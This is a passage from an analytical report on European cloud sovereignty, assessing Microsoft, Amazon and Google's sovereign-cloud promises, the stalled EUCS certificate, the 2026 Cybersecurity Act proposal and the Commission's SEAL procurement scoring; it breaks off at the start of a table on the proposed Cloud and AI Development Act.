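On 30 April 2025 Microsoft announced five commitments to Europe, on infrastructure, resilience, privacy, cybersecurity and competitiveness. Some are ordinary business plans, such as expanding its European data-centre capacity by 40% in two years. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm that follows the company, left open whether the package was "more theatre or reality", and the answer varies from promise to promise.

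Microsoft's firmest promise is to use every legal means available, including going to court, to contest any government order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe. It offered to write this promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, binding the US parent as well as its subsidiaries. According to a later Microsoft overview of the commitments, European government customers now have the clause in their data protection terms.

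A government could therefore sue Microsoft for failing to fight an order, but not for fighting it and losing. The wording may not cover an order to stop serving one sanctioned official, since that is not obviously an order to cease cloud operations in Europe. It also may not cover the hospital in Lyon, which is a public body but not a national government. Microsoft points to its record of suing the US government, but its examples concern data privacy and immigration, and US courts tend to defer more to the president on sanctions and export controls.

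Microsoft also promised that a board made up only of European nationals would oversee its European data-centre operations. The board took office on 26 June 2025. Its members are employees of Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, the subsidiary that owns Microsoft's data-centre companies in Europe. The overview mentions no decision the board could take against the parent company's wishes, so the board probably offers little protection in a conflict.

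If litigation failed, Microsoft would fall back on European partners. It promised to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give the partners the legal right to use them if a court forced it to suspend services. The overview, which dates from after the board took office, still describes the main partnership as a plan, in which Microsoft and Delos "will" set up a European-run environment that public bodies and highly regulated companies could move to. The overview does not mention the Swiss copies.

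The hospital would have to move to another operator's data centres in the middle of a crisis, along with many other customers. Microsoft has more than 200 data centres in Europe, while SAP set up Delos to serve the German public sector. Delos also runs Microsoft's software and would presumably stop receiving updates at the same time. The copies of the code would help, but the partners would have far fewer engineers than Microsoft to maintain it. They might also have to argue about whether a US export ban covered the code in Switzerland.

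Microsoft's privacy pledges mostly restated what it already offered. Its contracts commit it to challenge any government demand for the data of European companies and public bodies where it has legal grounds. They also provide for compensation if Microsoft discloses data in response to a request that violates EU data protection law. Few sovereignty promises include compensation for failure, so this one is more valuable than it may sound, even though it assumes that disclosure could happen.

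### Microsoft's sovereign products

In June 2025 Microsoft grouped its offers for Europe under the name Microsoft Sovereign Cloud. According to Microsoft's *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations*, the name covers a Sovereign Public Cloud, a Sovereign Private Cloud and the partner clouds Bleu and Delos.

The Sovereign Public Cloud runs in Microsoft's ordinary European data centres, and customers don't have to move anything to use it. Directions on Microsoft noted that it was an existing service with new features and a new name. One of these features is Data Guardian. When an engineer outside Europe needs to connect to a system that holds European data, Microsoft staff who live in Europe must approve the connection and watch it live. A tamper-evident log records the session.

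SecNumCloud requires similar supervision of outside engineers, but if a Google engineer needed to connect to S3NS, the observer would work for a French company. Under Data Guardian, the engineer and the observer both work for Microsoft, and the same US parent can instruct both.

External key management gives stronger protection, because customers keep the encryption keys on their own hardware or with a third party. Microsoft offers confidential computing for data in use by software, processing it in a sealed part of the hardware that only the customer controls. Neither feature helps if Microsoft has to stop the service.

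The Sovereign Private Cloud does address that risk. It lets a customer run versions of Microsoft's cloud software, including its email and document servers, in the customer's own data centre. The customer can choose to run them with no connection to Microsoft, so that Microsoft can't switch them off remotely. But the customer has to buy and run the machines, which is much of the work that people rent a cloud to avoid, and would still depend on Microsoft for security fixes.

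### Amazon's separate European cloud

In October 2023, Amazon announced the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud for Europe (Amazon, 2023). *AWS Unveils New Sovereign Controls and Governance Structure* later gave the end of 2025 as the launch date. The cloud opened in Brandenburg, Germany, on 15 January 2026, according to Amazon's *AWS Launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and Announces Expansion Across Europe* (2026). Amazon plans to invest more than €7.8 billion in it and to add smaller sites in Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal.

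AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes four German companies. Amazon owns AWS European Sovereign Cloud GmbH, which is the parent of the other three. One of these employs the operating staff, another owns and operates the infrastructure, and the third holds the digital certificates used to authenticate the machines.

Amazon's technical separation goes further than Microsoft's. Customers need a new account, which doesn't work with Amazon's other regions. The service has its own systems for logins, billing and measuring usage, and its own domain name servers, which convert web addresses into the numerical addresses of machines. This matters because a cloud with all its servers in Brandenburg could still fail if it depended on a login system in the United States.

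The staff who run the cloud live and work in the EU, and Amazon is gradually restricting these jobs to EU citizens. The addendum to the customer agreement (AWS, 2025) does not yet require citizenship. It allows EU residents or EU citizens to do the work, provided that they do it in the EU and are employed by an AWS company registered there, so an American engineer living in Potsdam would qualify under those conditions.

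Amazon changed several of its June 2025 promises before the launch. It expanded the advisory board from four members to five and raised the minimum number of independent members from one to two. According to AWS, the two independent members are a retired French general who held a senior NATO command and a former Twitter executive. The other three members work for Amazon. Within months, Stéphane Israël, the former head of the rocket company Arianespace, replaced Kathrin Renz, whom Amazon had presented as the first managing director.

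Other changes were less favourable to customers. In June, Amazon promised the same range of services as on the rest of AWS, which had more than 240, but the sovereign cloud opened with just over 90. Amazon had also promised that authorised staff in the EU would have independent access to a copy of the source code needed to maintain the services, but by January it had added the words "in exceptional cases".

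### How Amazon would handle a US order

*AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud* (Mogull, 2026) welcomed the service as a tremendous advance but warned companies to learn its limits. Amazon's own contract contains several of those limits.

The addendum forbids AWS to move customers' content out of the EU unless the customer asks for it or a valid and binding government order requires it. The exception for government orders covers any government, including that of the US. When AWS receives an order, it must first try to redirect the authority to the customer. If it still has to disclose the content, it must notify the customer where the law allows, and challenge the order if it conflicts with EU law or is too broad. If these steps fail, AWS will disclose only the minimum necessary.

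Suppose the hospital in Lyon moves its records to Brandenburg and a US court orders Amazon to produce them. According to the addendum, AWS staff outside the EU have no technical way to access the files. Amazon would have to ask its German companies to fetch them, and the staff of those companies must follow EU law under their terms of employment.

InfoQ (2026) collected engineers' reactions to this arrangement. One thought Amazon could tell the US government that its European staff had refused. Sceptics replied that Amazon could disguise the commands it sent them or temporarily send American employees to Europe. Sending Americans would break the contract's staffing rule unless they were EU residents or citizens and worked for an AWS company registered in the EU. A disguised command would be harder to rule out. InfoQ also reported that AWS had not answered public questions about a US warrant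 for military data and about what would prevent a remote shutdown.

German company law normally lets the owner of a GmbH, a private limited company, instruct its managing directors and dismiss them. The directors don't have to carry out an unlawful instruction, so they could refuse to break EU data protection law. But a US court that applied the control test from the 1959 bank case could penalise the parent company.

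AWS says that its sovereign cloud has its own governance framework, which gives the directors and the advisory board additional rights. Customers get 12 months' notice of any material change to the German parent company's articles of association. AWS can skip the notice if the law requires the change. It can also skip it if the board unanimously agrees that the change does not harm the cloud's independence, so either independent member can insist on notice by withholding agreement.

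Amazon also claims that the cloud could run indefinitely if it lost contact with the rest of the world. In the contract, Amazon describes the cloud as "designed to operate independently and indefinitely" and promises that customers could still retrieve their content and that AWS would maintain the cloud's security with staff able to work independently. Customers can enforce these commitments, but Amazon cites no test in which it cut the cloud's outside connections.

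A broken cable is also easier to deal with than a US ban. If the US government forbade Amazon to serve a European ministry, the connections would still work, but Amazon would still own the German companies, so their directors would have to defy it to keep the service running. AWS promises 12 months' notice before it closes the region, but not if it has to close it to comply with the law, and the contract doesn't specify which country's law. If the directors did defy Amazon, their staff would have to maintain the software from the copied source code. Amazon's European engineers helped to develop its core computing system, so they might keep the service running longer than the six to twelve months that ANSSI's director general estimated for S3NS and Bleu, but the claim that they could do so "indefinitely" still seems optimistic.

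Amazon has hired outside auditors to check whether its cloud's design and operation match the company's own commitments, using a standard Amazon wrote, the Sovereign Reference Framework. The launch announcement already called the framework independently validated, while Amazon's FAQ describes the audit as still under way. The audit can catch Amazon breaking its own rules, but customers can't learn from it whether those rules are strict enough. Under SecNumCloud, ANSSI writes the rules and decides how strict they should be.

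Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was more welcoming than French rules would allow ANSSI to be. It helped design the cloud, and its president, Claudia Plattner, said that the future of hyperscalers in Europe lay in such offerings. She also said the BSI would closely monitor how Amazon implemented the sovereignty features.

### Google's three products

Gallot (2025) presented three Google products on 21 May 2025 in *Advancing sovereignty, choice, and security in the cloud for our customers*. Data Boundary adds controls to Google's public cloud, Dedicated is the version that S3NS runs in France, and Air-Gapped is a complete system that needs no connection to an outside network.

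Data Boundary customers choose where Google stores and processes their content. They can keep their encryption keys outside Google's infrastructure, see the reason for each request to use a key, and refuse any request. For Google's office software, they can encrypt documents before sending them to Google. These controls protect readable data about as well as Microsoft's external keys do and, like those keys, do nothing to keep the service running.

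Air-Gapped offers the most protection against a shutdown. According to Google Cloud's *Sovereign Cloud*, Google can't switch it off remotely. Google built it from open-source components, so engineers outside Google could probably maintain parts of it. The US government authorised it in 2024 to host Top Secret data, which suggests that the isolation is strong. But it offers a narrower range of services, and Google aims it mainly at defence and intelligence customers. Google also offers to operate it, so customers who fear US orders would be safer running it themselves or having a European partner do so.

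Google's public statements contain fewer legal promises than Microsoft's. Gallot refers to strong contractual commitments without listing them. A later Google Cloud text mentions commitments to help keep services running "in extreme circumstances", which is much vaguer than a promise to sue.

Google has made more progress on Dedicated, which already has its French certificate and is listed by Google Cloud as a preview in Germany. In November 2025, Google also opened a centre in Munich where customers and partners can work with its sovereign products (Google Cloud, 2025). The centre may help Google's sales, but it adds no protection from US law.

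### What makes the promises enforceable

*Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, the US law firm Baker Donelson's advice to cloud customers, treats contractual assurances as materially weaker than technical controls that customers can enforce and audit. By that standard, some of the best-known pledges are weaker than lesser-known ones.

| Promise | What backs it | State of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: contest suspension orders | Contract term for government customers | In the contracts |
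| Microsoft: European board | Mainly reputation | In place since June 2025 |
| Microsoft: Swiss code copies and continuity partners | Reputation, until partners have contracts | Delos agreement still planned in the later overview |
| Microsoft: independent audit of its European commitments | Reputation, until an auditor reports | Still planned in the later overview |
| Microsoft and Google: keys held outside the provider | Technical fact, if the customer uses it | Google's on sale; Microsoft announced its version in June 2025 |
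| Amazon: operation by staff in the EU | Contract term; audit against Amazon's own framework | In force; moving towards EU citizens only |
| Amazon: running without outside connections | Technical design; contract term | No public test cited |
| Amazon: source code for staff in the EU | Reputation | Narrowed to exceptional cases |
| Google: operation by a local partner | Technical fact; state certificate in France | Certified in France, preview in Germany |
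| Google: air-gapped system | Technical fact, if Google does not operate it | On sale |

Amazon says that nobody, including its own staff, can read customers' data while its Nitro computing system is processing it. NCC Group, a security consultancy that Amazon hired, reviewed the design and found no mechanism for such access. The review is useful evidence about that design, but Amazon writes the software and could change it. AWS's list of services that its operators can't see into includes computing and key management, but no storage or database service.

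Contract terms can change too. AWS includes the addendum in its general service terms, which are part of a customer agreement that AWS updates from time to time. A large ministry may be able to negotiate a fixed version, but a hospital probably can't.

### The prosecutor's email

The first serious test of trust began in February 2025, before Microsoft made its April commitments, when Donald Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The court's judges had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The sanctions barred US companies from providing services to Khan, and the court used Microsoft's email.

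On 15 May 2025 the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (*Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, copied to a mailing list by De Martin, 2025). Microsoft had not responded to the agency's request for comment. *Criminal Court*, from heise online, also reported that Microsoft had blocked the account after the sanctions.

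Microsoft disputed this, arguing that the court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, then told journalists that the company's actions had "in no way included the termination of services to the ICC", as heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* adds that Microsoft said it had stayed in contact with the court while Khan's account was disconnected.

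These statements leave open who disconnected him. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the New York Times that Microsoft had suspended the account in consultation with the court and had since changed its policies. Microsoft later apologised to a UK parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the case and asked for a correction, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Microsoft maintained that the court decided who had access.

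Smith's denial concerns services to the court as an institution, so it is compatible with most of what the others reported. Nobody seems to dispute that Khan lost his account or that the US sanctions were the reason. If the court removed him itself, perhaps to protect everyone else's email, the sanctions led to the loss of his account without any order to Microsoft to shut down its service. Microsoft's promise to contest suspension orders probably wouldn't have applied, because it covers orders to cease cloud operations and Microsoft offered it to national governments and the Commission, not to international courts.

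A company can also cut off a customer without a government order. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some AI services and Netherlands-based cloud storage used by Israel's defence ministry, after its own review supported parts of a report in The Guardian. Many people welcomed the decision, but the April commitments contain no promise that Microsoft won't turn off selected services for a government on its own judgement.

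### The hearing in the French Senate

The second test concerned access to data. On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector (French Senate, *Convocation*, 2025).

The senators asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's explicit agreement. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he could not. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

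Lawyers could have given the senators the same answer years earlier, and any honest executive of a US company would have had to give it. It was still damaging because it came under oath from a company that had spent the spring reassuring European governments. Six days later, Microsoft announced its Sovereign Public Cloud with the claim that it "ensures customer data stays in Europe, under European Law". External keys could make that true of readable data for customers who use them, but it can't be true in general if Microsoft has to obey a US order.

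French politicians continued to raise the issue on 13 May 2026, when a National Assembly inquiry into digital dependence questioned Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, and representatives of other US technology companies, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026).

### How often US orders succeed

The companies reply that such orders are rare and that they fight them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) says that since it began reporting the number in 2020, it has not disclosed to the US government any company or government content stored outside the United States. It credits legal safeguards, US Justice Department policy and its own technical controls. Microsoft says it has rarely had to go to court to protect European data, but its April announcement gives no count.

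Amazon's figure of zero is evidence that ordinary criminal investigations have seldom, if ever, reached European companies' files on AWS. It is weaker evidence about intelligence orders, because US law restricts what companies may publish about them. The figure also excludes individual customers, and it covers only content, not account records or other data about customers. A ministry can't learn much about how a future US administration would use its powers from a record that starts in 2020.

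Microsoft also claims that its litigation led Congress in 2018 to guarantee its right to object to US demands that conflict with EU law. This overstates the 2018 law, the CLOUD Act. The Act's specific right to object depends on a data-access agreement with the US, which the EU doesn't have. AWS claims, more cautiously, that the Act recognised providers' right to challenge requests that conflict with another country's laws.

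AWS also argues that executive actions can't contradict laws passed by Congress, including the CLOUD Act. This offers some reassurance about warrants but much less about sanctions, because Congress has already given the president broad power to impose sanctions in a declared emergency. Khan lost his mailbox under such an order, and a case like his would not appear in a count of data disclosures.

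## The failed attempt to write immunity into an EU-wide certificate

France wanted the rest of the EU to adopt the idea behind section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, that a cloud provider should be protected from non-European law. The obvious place for it was EUCS, a planned EU certificate for the security of cloud services. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, added ownership conditions to its drafts, narrowed them after protests and removed them in March 2024. The EU still has no cloud certificate.

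### How the EU makes a certificate

Under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, the EU can create certificates that every member state must recognise. Roschier's *Cybersecurity Act* outlines the procedure. The Commission asks ENISA for a draft, called a candidate scheme, and then turns it into law through an implementing act, which is secondary legislation that Parliament doesn't vote on. Officials from the national certification authorities advise ENISA on the draft, and a committee of member states votes on the final act by qualified majority. No single government has a veto, but a few large ones together can prevent a majority.

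EUCS was meant to give buyers a certificate they could rely on, since a hospital, for example, can't inspect a provider's data centres itself. It was also meant to spare providers a separate audit in each country where they sell. EU certificates can have three levels: basic, substantial and high. At the basic level, evaluators may do little more than review documents. At the high level, they test whether the service can withstand attackers with considerable skill and resources.

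The certificate would be voluntary, but Skadden's *Latest draft of the European cybersecurity certification scheme* (2023) explains that NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, lets governments require "essential and important entities" to use certified services. These entities include hospitals, banks and energy companies. An ownership condition in EUCS could therefore have limited who could sell cloud services to a large part of a country's economy, whereas France requires SecNumCloud only for some of the state's own data.

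### From "high+" to a disclosure duty

ENISA published its first draft of the certification scheme in December 2020, according to Hogan Lovells' *EUCS* (2024). The ownership conditions came later, probably by early 2022, when ANSSI was finishing the current version of SecNumCloud. In May 2023, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint industry statement on the need for a swift adoption* (2023) said the dispute went back "well over a year".

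The conditions would have required providers to have their headquarters in the EU and to keep data there. Inside Privacy's *Implications of the EU cybersecurity scheme for cloud services* warned that the conditions could exclude non-EU companies from providing "high" level services to European customers.

In May 2023 ENISA tried to limit the damage by moving the conditions to a new top grade, "high+". Only companies based in the EU could operate a "high+" service, and no non-EU entity could have effective control over the provider, according to IAPP's *New draft EU Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services under review*. "Effective control" is a looser test than SecNumCloud's ceilings of 24% and 39%, and lawyers could have argued over whether a large minority stake met it.

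Under one 2023 draft, US cloud companies would have had to form a joint venture with an EU company and store and process customers' data in the EU to get the label, according to *EU drops sovereignty requirements in cybersecurity certification scheme document shows*, a Reuters story carried by VnExpress. They would have needed a venture like S3NS or Bleu to get the top grade anywhere in the EU. Later drafts also raised the possibility of certifying "trusted foreign cloud providers", according to R Street's *European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS)* (2024). This exception might have removed most of the rule's effect, depending on who decided which providers to trust.

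ENISA's draft of 22 March 2024 dropped the ownership conditions and returned to three levels. Providers would only have to say where they store and process data and which laws apply to them. At the "high" level, they would give this information in a verified attestation.

The hospital in Lyon would learn nothing new by asking AWS for this information, because it already knows that AWS must obey US law. Buyers would learn more from disclosure by a European provider with a US branch and many American customers, because they may not realise that such a company is exposed to US law.

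R Street's *Cybersecurity Score* (2024) expected the national authorities to adopt the draft that May or June. Instead the negotiations broke down, and Eurosmart's *European Cybersecurity certification scheme for Cloud Services and compatibility with EU regulations* later described the March draft as on hold.

### The case for immunity

The best argument for the French position is that a security certificate is incomplete if it ignores legal access. A certificate is supposed to show that data stays confidential and available. At the "high" level, evaluators check whether a service can resist very capable attackers, and the most capable attackers work for governments. It makes little sense to test whether a foreign government can break in but not whether it can order the provider to hand over data, since a patient's records lose their confidentiality either way.

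In April 2024 a group of European cloud providers and users asked for immunity criteria at the certificate's highest level, to protect the most sensitive data against unlawful access (Global Security Mag's *EUCS* (2024)). A letter summarised in IAPP's *A view from Brussels* cited the CLOUD Act and argued that the criteria would not restrict market access excessively, because the certificate was voluntary and only the top level would carry the condition. The point about the top level is fair, but the one about voluntariness is weaker because NIS2 lets governments make certification compulsory.

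France also warned that national rules would diverge under the March 2024 draft, which left immunity criteria to individual states. They have diverged to some extent, with SecNumCloud in France and C5 and C3A in Germany. Jean-Marie Mele, the security chief of S3NS, told LeMagIT in July 2026 that compliance sometimes takes effort out of proportion to the rest of a security team's work. A SecNumCloud certificate does not create a presumption that its holder complies with NIS2.

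A purely technical EUCS could also have displaced much of SecNumCloud, France's national certificate, because under the 2019 Act a national certificate loses its effect once an EU certificate covers the same services. France therefore had reason to prefer no EU certificate to one without immunity.

Some supporters were open about having a commercial motive. DIGITAL SME's *Changes to the EU Cloud Services Cybersecurity Certification Scheme*, from an association of small technology companies, argued that immunity criteria would also encourage European providers to develop trustworthy services. Those providers have a very small share of their home market, so the appeal is easy to see. This motive gave opponents grounds to call the proposal industrial policy, though it doesn't make the security argument wrong.

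### The case against it

The statement on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's site called the requirements "politically motivated" and denied that they would improve security. US cloud companies had an obvious interest in saying so, but the statement was also made on behalf of cloud customers. European banks, clearing houses, insurers and some start-ups complained separately that technical rules should prevail over political ones. Their opposition deserves more weight because they wanted to keep buying the services they used and had no stake in protecting Amazon's sales.

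Germany led the governments that opposed France. These governments, including the Netherlands, negotiated mostly in closed meetings. They are usually said to have feared higher costs, less choice and a trade dispute with the United States.

The premium on French certified services suggests that the fear about cost was justified. The fear about choice was also justified at the time, because neither S3NS nor Bleu had a certificate in 2024 and many member states have no large cloud company. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2406240299*, a letter in the German parliament's lobbying register, praised the March draft for giving European industry access to "best-in-class cybersecurity solutions". The danger of a trade dispute is harder to judge. BSA had already accused France of breaking its World Trade Organization commitments, and that complaint would have been stronger against a rule that NIS2 could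 extend to private companies in 27 countries.

The opponents' best argument was that ownership is a poor measure of security. A wholly French-owned provider may still install updates late and lose its customers' files to criminals. Such losses are probably much more common than US warrants for European public data. Ownership is an imperfect guide even to legal exposure, since a US court accepted a suit against the German company Scrutinizer. Under the "high+" plan, even the best-defended US service could not have earned the top grade, and buyers comparing grades might have concluded that its defences were worse than those of a smaller European rival.

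Both arguments are sound, and they don't really conflict. The opponents were right that ownership should not decide a security grade, but buyers still need reliable information about foreign control. The sensible solution is to grade security and foreign control separately, which is roughly the position the Commission reached in 2026, after two more years without a certificate.

### The revision proposed in January 2026

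On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed a replacement for the Cybersecurity Act in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It acknowledged that "debates about data sovereignty" had helped to delay the certificates. On immunity, the Commission sided with Germany's camp of 2024. EU certificates would address only technical risks, as Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026) confirms, and would stay voluntary unless another EU or national law made them compulsory.

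The Commission put non-technical risks in a separate part of the proposal, on supply chains. These risks explicitly include the jurisdiction a supplier is subject to. The Commission considers cloud computing one of the exposed supply chains.

The Commission or at least three member states could start the process by requesting a risk assessment, which should take no more than six months. If a foreign country appeared to pose a serious and structural risk, the Commission could designate it. Companies established in that country or controlled from it would then count as high-risk suppliers. The Commission could forbid hospitals, energy companies and other critical organisations to use those suppliers' components in key systems.

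High-risk suppliers would also be barred from holding EU cybersecurity certificates, and authorities would have to withdraw any existing ones. Foreign control would therefore still affect certification, but normally only for companies tied to a designated country, whereas "high+" would have required every provider to show that it was free of non-EU control.

The United States is unlikely to be designated. The Commission would have to consider whether a country's laws make companies report software flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them, whether the country lacks independent courts and democratic oversight, and whether hackers operate from its territory while its government refuses to cooperate. These criteria fit China much better. They do not include a power to demand customers' data, like the one in the CLOUD Act, though the Commission could also consider relevant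 findings from risk assessments.

The proposal does contain powers that could reach US cloud companies without any designation. After a risk assessment, the Commission could restrict critical organisations' transfers of data to non-EU countries or require them to disable remote access to key systems. It could also require that national authorities vet staff, or that organisations use more than one supplier. Several of these measures resemble SecNumCloud's technical clauses. In exceptional cases, if one foreign-controlled company's products posed a significant risk to at least three member states, the Commission could forbid critical organisations to use them. The company would then also lose the right to hold EU certificates. But member states would vote on each of these measures, so the governments that resisted "high+" would have another chance to object. *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026),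 by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, generally welcomed the supply-chain framework but called for a clearer and more predictable procedure for such far-reaching measures.

The Commission also wants to speed up certification by giving ENISA 12 months to prepare each draft. This would not have saved EUCS, because the delay came mostly after the first draft. Deliberations began in December 2019, according to Global Security Mag, and ENISA published that draft a year later. The following years were spent on a political disagreement that a drafting deadline could not have settled. Removing requirements on foreign control from the certificate is more likely to help.

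The European Commission said in its *Cybersecurity package questions answers* that the revised Act and the planned Cloud and AI Development Act would together fill the gaps on sovereignty, and that EUCS was now "set up for a successful conclusion". According to LeMagIT, Germany now accepts a non-technical sovereignty criterion in European certification, which it had resisted before Donald Trump returned to office.

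EUCS is still a draft. Mele said in July 2026 that the Commission had "killed" it, and no version later than March 2024 seems to have appeared. The revised Act isn't law either, though the Commission hopes for a political agreement by early 2027, according to Karniyevich's *New EU Cybersecurity Package* (2026). Parliament's research service found a strong case for reform but several gaps in the Commission's analysis, according to Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps*.

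### Why France could act alone

France imposed on its own a condition that the 27 member states could not agree on. ANSSI added the condition to SecNumCloud in 2022 without needing any foreign government's consent. On 21 May 2024, two months after ENISA deleted the condition from EUCS, a French law made protection from foreign access compulsory for the state's most sensitive data. The draft decree implementing the law later met no objections in Brussels.

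The decision was also easier for France than for most of the others. The French state pays the higher prices itself, and much of the money goes to French companies such as OVHcloud, Thales and Orange. A small country without a cloud industry would pay the same premium to foreign suppliers. The French rule also covers much less than EUCS might have covered through NIS2, so banks and insurers had less reason to oppose it.

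A national condition puts less pressure on US cloud companies than an EU-wide one, because it covers a smaller market. Even so, Google adapted its software for S3NS, which got its certificate in December 2025, 21 months after the EU gave up on an EU-wide immunity requirement. This is good evidence against the claim that such a requirement shuts out US technology. It doesn't show that "high+" would have worked on the 2024 timetable, when customers in some countries might have had no qualified supplier.

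A revived EUCS could still put the French condition at risk. DAC Beachcroft notes that the 2026 proposal would no longer permit national certificates with the same subject and scope as an EU one. Most of SecNumCloud's requirements are technical and could overlap with EUCS, but the ownership limits in Section 19.6 would not. France could probably keep those limits as a separate national rule, because the proposal lets governments keep stricter supply-chain rules that are compatible with EU law. However, ANSSI now checks the limits as part of SecNumCloud certification, so if EUCS replaced that certificate, France would need a separate way to check them.

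## The Commission's sovereignty scores and the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

While the EU-wide certificate was stalled, the European Commission began setting sovereignty conditions as a customer. In October 2025 it invited bids to supply cloud services to the EU institutions and published a method for scoring each bidder's independence from foreign control. In June 2026 it proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which would require public bodies across the EU to buy on broadly similar terms. The scoring method and the proposed act use different scales, so a service may rank low on one and fairly high on the other.

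### A minimum level and a score

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) divides sovereignty into eight objectives. The buyer assigns the bidder a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL) from 0 to 4 for each. At SEAL-0, companies or governments outside the EU have exclusive control, and only non-EU law applies. At SEAL-1, EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce. At SEAL-2, EU law is enforceable, but outsiders keep indirect control and the service still depends on them in important ways. At SEAL-3, outsiders have only marginal control. At SEAL-4, control is entirely within the EU, and the service has no critical dependence on anyone outside it.

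The buyer sets a minimum level for each of the eight objectives and rejects any bid that falls short on any of them. It also gives each bid a sovereignty score out of 100, which counts towards the bid's mark for quality. To get the score, the buyer divides the bidder's points on each objective by the maximum, multiplies by the objective's weight, and adds up the results.

Delta is an invented Dutch company that runs a US supplier's cloud platform in its own data centres with its own staff. The table uses the Commission's weights and made-up results for Delta.

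| Objective | Main concern | Weight | Delta's result | Points | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Who owns, finances and directs the provider | 15 | 80% | 12 | 3 |
| Legal and jurisdictional | Exposure to foreign law | 10 | 70% | 7 | 2 |
| Data and AI | Who holds the keys and where the data is | 10 | 90% | 9 | 3 |
| Operational | Whether Europeans can run it alone | 15 | 60% | 9 | 2 |
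| Supply chain | Origin of hardware and software | 20 | 40% | 8 | 2 |
| Technology | Open standards and open-source code | 15 | 40% | 6 | 2 |
| Security and compliance | Certificates, monitoring, security fixes | 10 | 90% | 9 | 3 |
| Environmental | Energy use and raw materials | 5 | 60% | 3 | 2 |
| Total | | 100 | | 63 | 2 |

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* explains that the overall level is the lowest level in any objective, so Delta's is SEAL-2. If the minimum is SEAL-3, the buyer rejects Delta's bid regardless of its score. If the minimum is SEAL-2, Delta beats a rival that has 80 points but only SEAL-1 for legal exposure, because the buyer rejects the rival before comparing scores.

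Legal exposure started the European debate but carries only 10% of the score. The Commission explains that the purchasing procedure already contains significant safeguards on that point. Delta would gain three points by raising its legal result from 70% to 100%, and the same number by raising its supply-chain result from 40% to 55%. Once a bidder has passed the minimum, the score therefore mostly rewards it for using European technology.

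The buyer assesses bidders using their answers to a questionnaire, the documents they attach and public information. In the first tender, the questionnaire had 43 questions, 19 of which bidders had to answer separately for every technical layer of their service. (The European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) counts 48 criteria.) The method is quick. The Commission went from invitation to award in six months, whereas a SecNumCloud certificate takes two to three years. But the method relies heavily on what bidders declare about themselves. The Commission lists this among its lessons from the tender because evaluating the declarations took its staff significant effort.

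### The €180 million contract

On 17 April 2026 the Commission chose four groups to supply cloud services to the EU institutions for six years. The contract is worth €180 million, according to Reuters' *EU Commission awards 180 million euro cloud contract to four European providers* (2026). That averages €30 million a year, about 0.05% of the European cloud market in 2024, so the tender matters mainly as a model for other buyers.

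The minimum was SEAL-2. The European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) reports that three of the four winners reached SEAL-3: STACKIT of Germany, Scaleway, and Post Telecom of Luxembourg with its French partners OVHcloud and CleverCloud. The fourth, the Belgian telecoms company Proximus, reached SEAL-2. It uses services from S3NS, the Thales company that runs Google's cloud software, and from Clarence and the French AI company Mistral.

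The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026) treated the choice of Proximus as a sign that non-European technology can count as sovereign under strict enough governance. The Commission drew the same conclusion but added that such technology meets the "minimum level" required.

S3NS had the SecNumCloud certificate when it helped Proximus reach SEAL-2, while Scaleway reached SEAL-3 without one. SecNumCloud allows dependence on a foreign supplier's software, but the Commission's method penalises it. The certificate would be more informative for a ministry that worries most about US warrants, and the SEAL for one that worries about losing its supplier.

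The Commission also said that the winners "cannot be blocked by a non-EU third party". Its guidance is more cautious about services at SEAL-2, which would continue after a break with the technology supplier but without updates or security fixes. ANSSI's director general estimated that S3NS could last six to twelve months in that situation, so the Commission's statement would hold for the first weeks of a dispute and become less true after that.

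The Commission's claim that SEAL-3 services are "immune from supply chain disruption" is also too strong, since its framework still allows marginal foreign control at that level. No bidder can avoid foreign hardware. The Commission concedes that SEAL-4, the top level, is not relevant today because Europe depends on others for chips and other equipment, and it suggests relaxing that level for now. Relaxing it would also help buyers distinguish providers that a foreign company could take over from those that it couldn't.

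### The four levels of the proposed Act

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) on 3 June 2026. Its sovereignty rules, in a part headed "Autonomy", create four grades of protection, called Union assurance levels, and require public bodies to buy cloud services that authorities have recognised at one of these levels. The Act also covers data-centre permits, AI research and open-source software.

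The criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). A provider must meet every criterion for its level and the levels below it.

| Subject | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
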